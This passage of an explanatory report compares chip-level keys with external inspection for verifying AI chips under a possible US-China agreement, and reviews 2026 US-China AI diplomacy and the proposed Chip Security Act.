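| Cost on $12 billion of chips | About 0.2 percent for inspectors, plus design reviews, imaging and any redesign | A target below 10 percent, ideally below 1 percent, or $120 million to $1.2 billion |
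| Time to deploy | Months if the chips already have suitable keys; years if they need new circuits | A target of weeks or months |
| Chips already sold | Not covered | Covered once they are in a guarded site |
| Undeclared chips | Found if they pass through a supervised plant | Not found |
| Evidence about the work a chip does | None from the key alone | Detailed records of each task |

The draft's percentages and deployment time are goals, and nobody has measured them on a working system. Baker and colleagues list suitable taps, methods for analysing the taps' data and small trusted computer clusters among the things still to be developed or built. They expect both on-chip and external checks to remain open to evasion until that research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though their reliability is uncertain.

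External checks have a large advantage for chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. Any of China's chips that left the factory before an agreement would have no supervised key, but they could still go into guarded data centers.

Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but may miss smaller ones. Factory inspection can't locate a hidden data center by itself, but it can show how many chips are missing. If inspectors counted 750,000 new chips leaving China's test plants and only 740,000 arriving at guarded sites, they would know to look for the other 10,000.

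That comparison depends more on honest counts and sealed boxes than on keys. If every chip went straight from a supervised test floor to a guarded data center and stayed there, a device identifier would mostly suffice. A key becomes valuable when chips move between sites, when guards are absent, or when someone might replace a new chip with an old one that carries the same identifier. For China, a sensible order would be to count production and guard the largest data centers first, then add supervised keys when a new Ascend design can support them.

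### Diplomacy and law in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they haven't announced any talks about inspecting chip factories. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

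Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agenda included best practices for testing advanced models, human control and the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The next day, Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

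Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts told VOA they expected a way to report incidents, not a comprehensive agreement on AI. One of them, Paul Triolo, said each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents. Either government could use such a channel to complain about an undeclared chip plant, but the channel would not give it the right to visit the plant.

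In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether advanced AI chips sold abroad have been diverted. In December, Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this year's.

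The final wording wasn't public at that point. A House version from June, Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, shows what the Act might contain. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips, which could be a location check or an audit at the customer's site. The amendment doesn't require device keys or regulate how a factory installs them. It exempts companies that only fabricate chips, doesn't apply to chips in the United States, and gives American officials no way to inspect a plant in China.

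The June text of the Act says only that nothing in the section directs the government to require a kill switch. This is weaker than the explicit ban that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Act contains. Chinese officials who worried about the H20 would notice that a chipmaker could still include a kill switch.

The Act would still depend on how keys are provisioned. The Action Fund expects location checks to use the attestation that NVIDIA's chips already offer, and a signed reply is only as reliable as the key that signs it. A law that relies on those keys without regulating how they are created leaves that decision to NVIDIA and its contractors.

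Two other parts of the June text come closer to covering key provisioning. The first would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and require anyone involved in designing or making the chip to supply the information needed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. The second requires a study, due within two years, of possible improvements to the mechanisms. Where needed, the department would support research into tracing chips throughout their life. That research could include how a chip gets its key, but Rehman calculates that any resulting requirement might not take effect until about four years after the Act passes.
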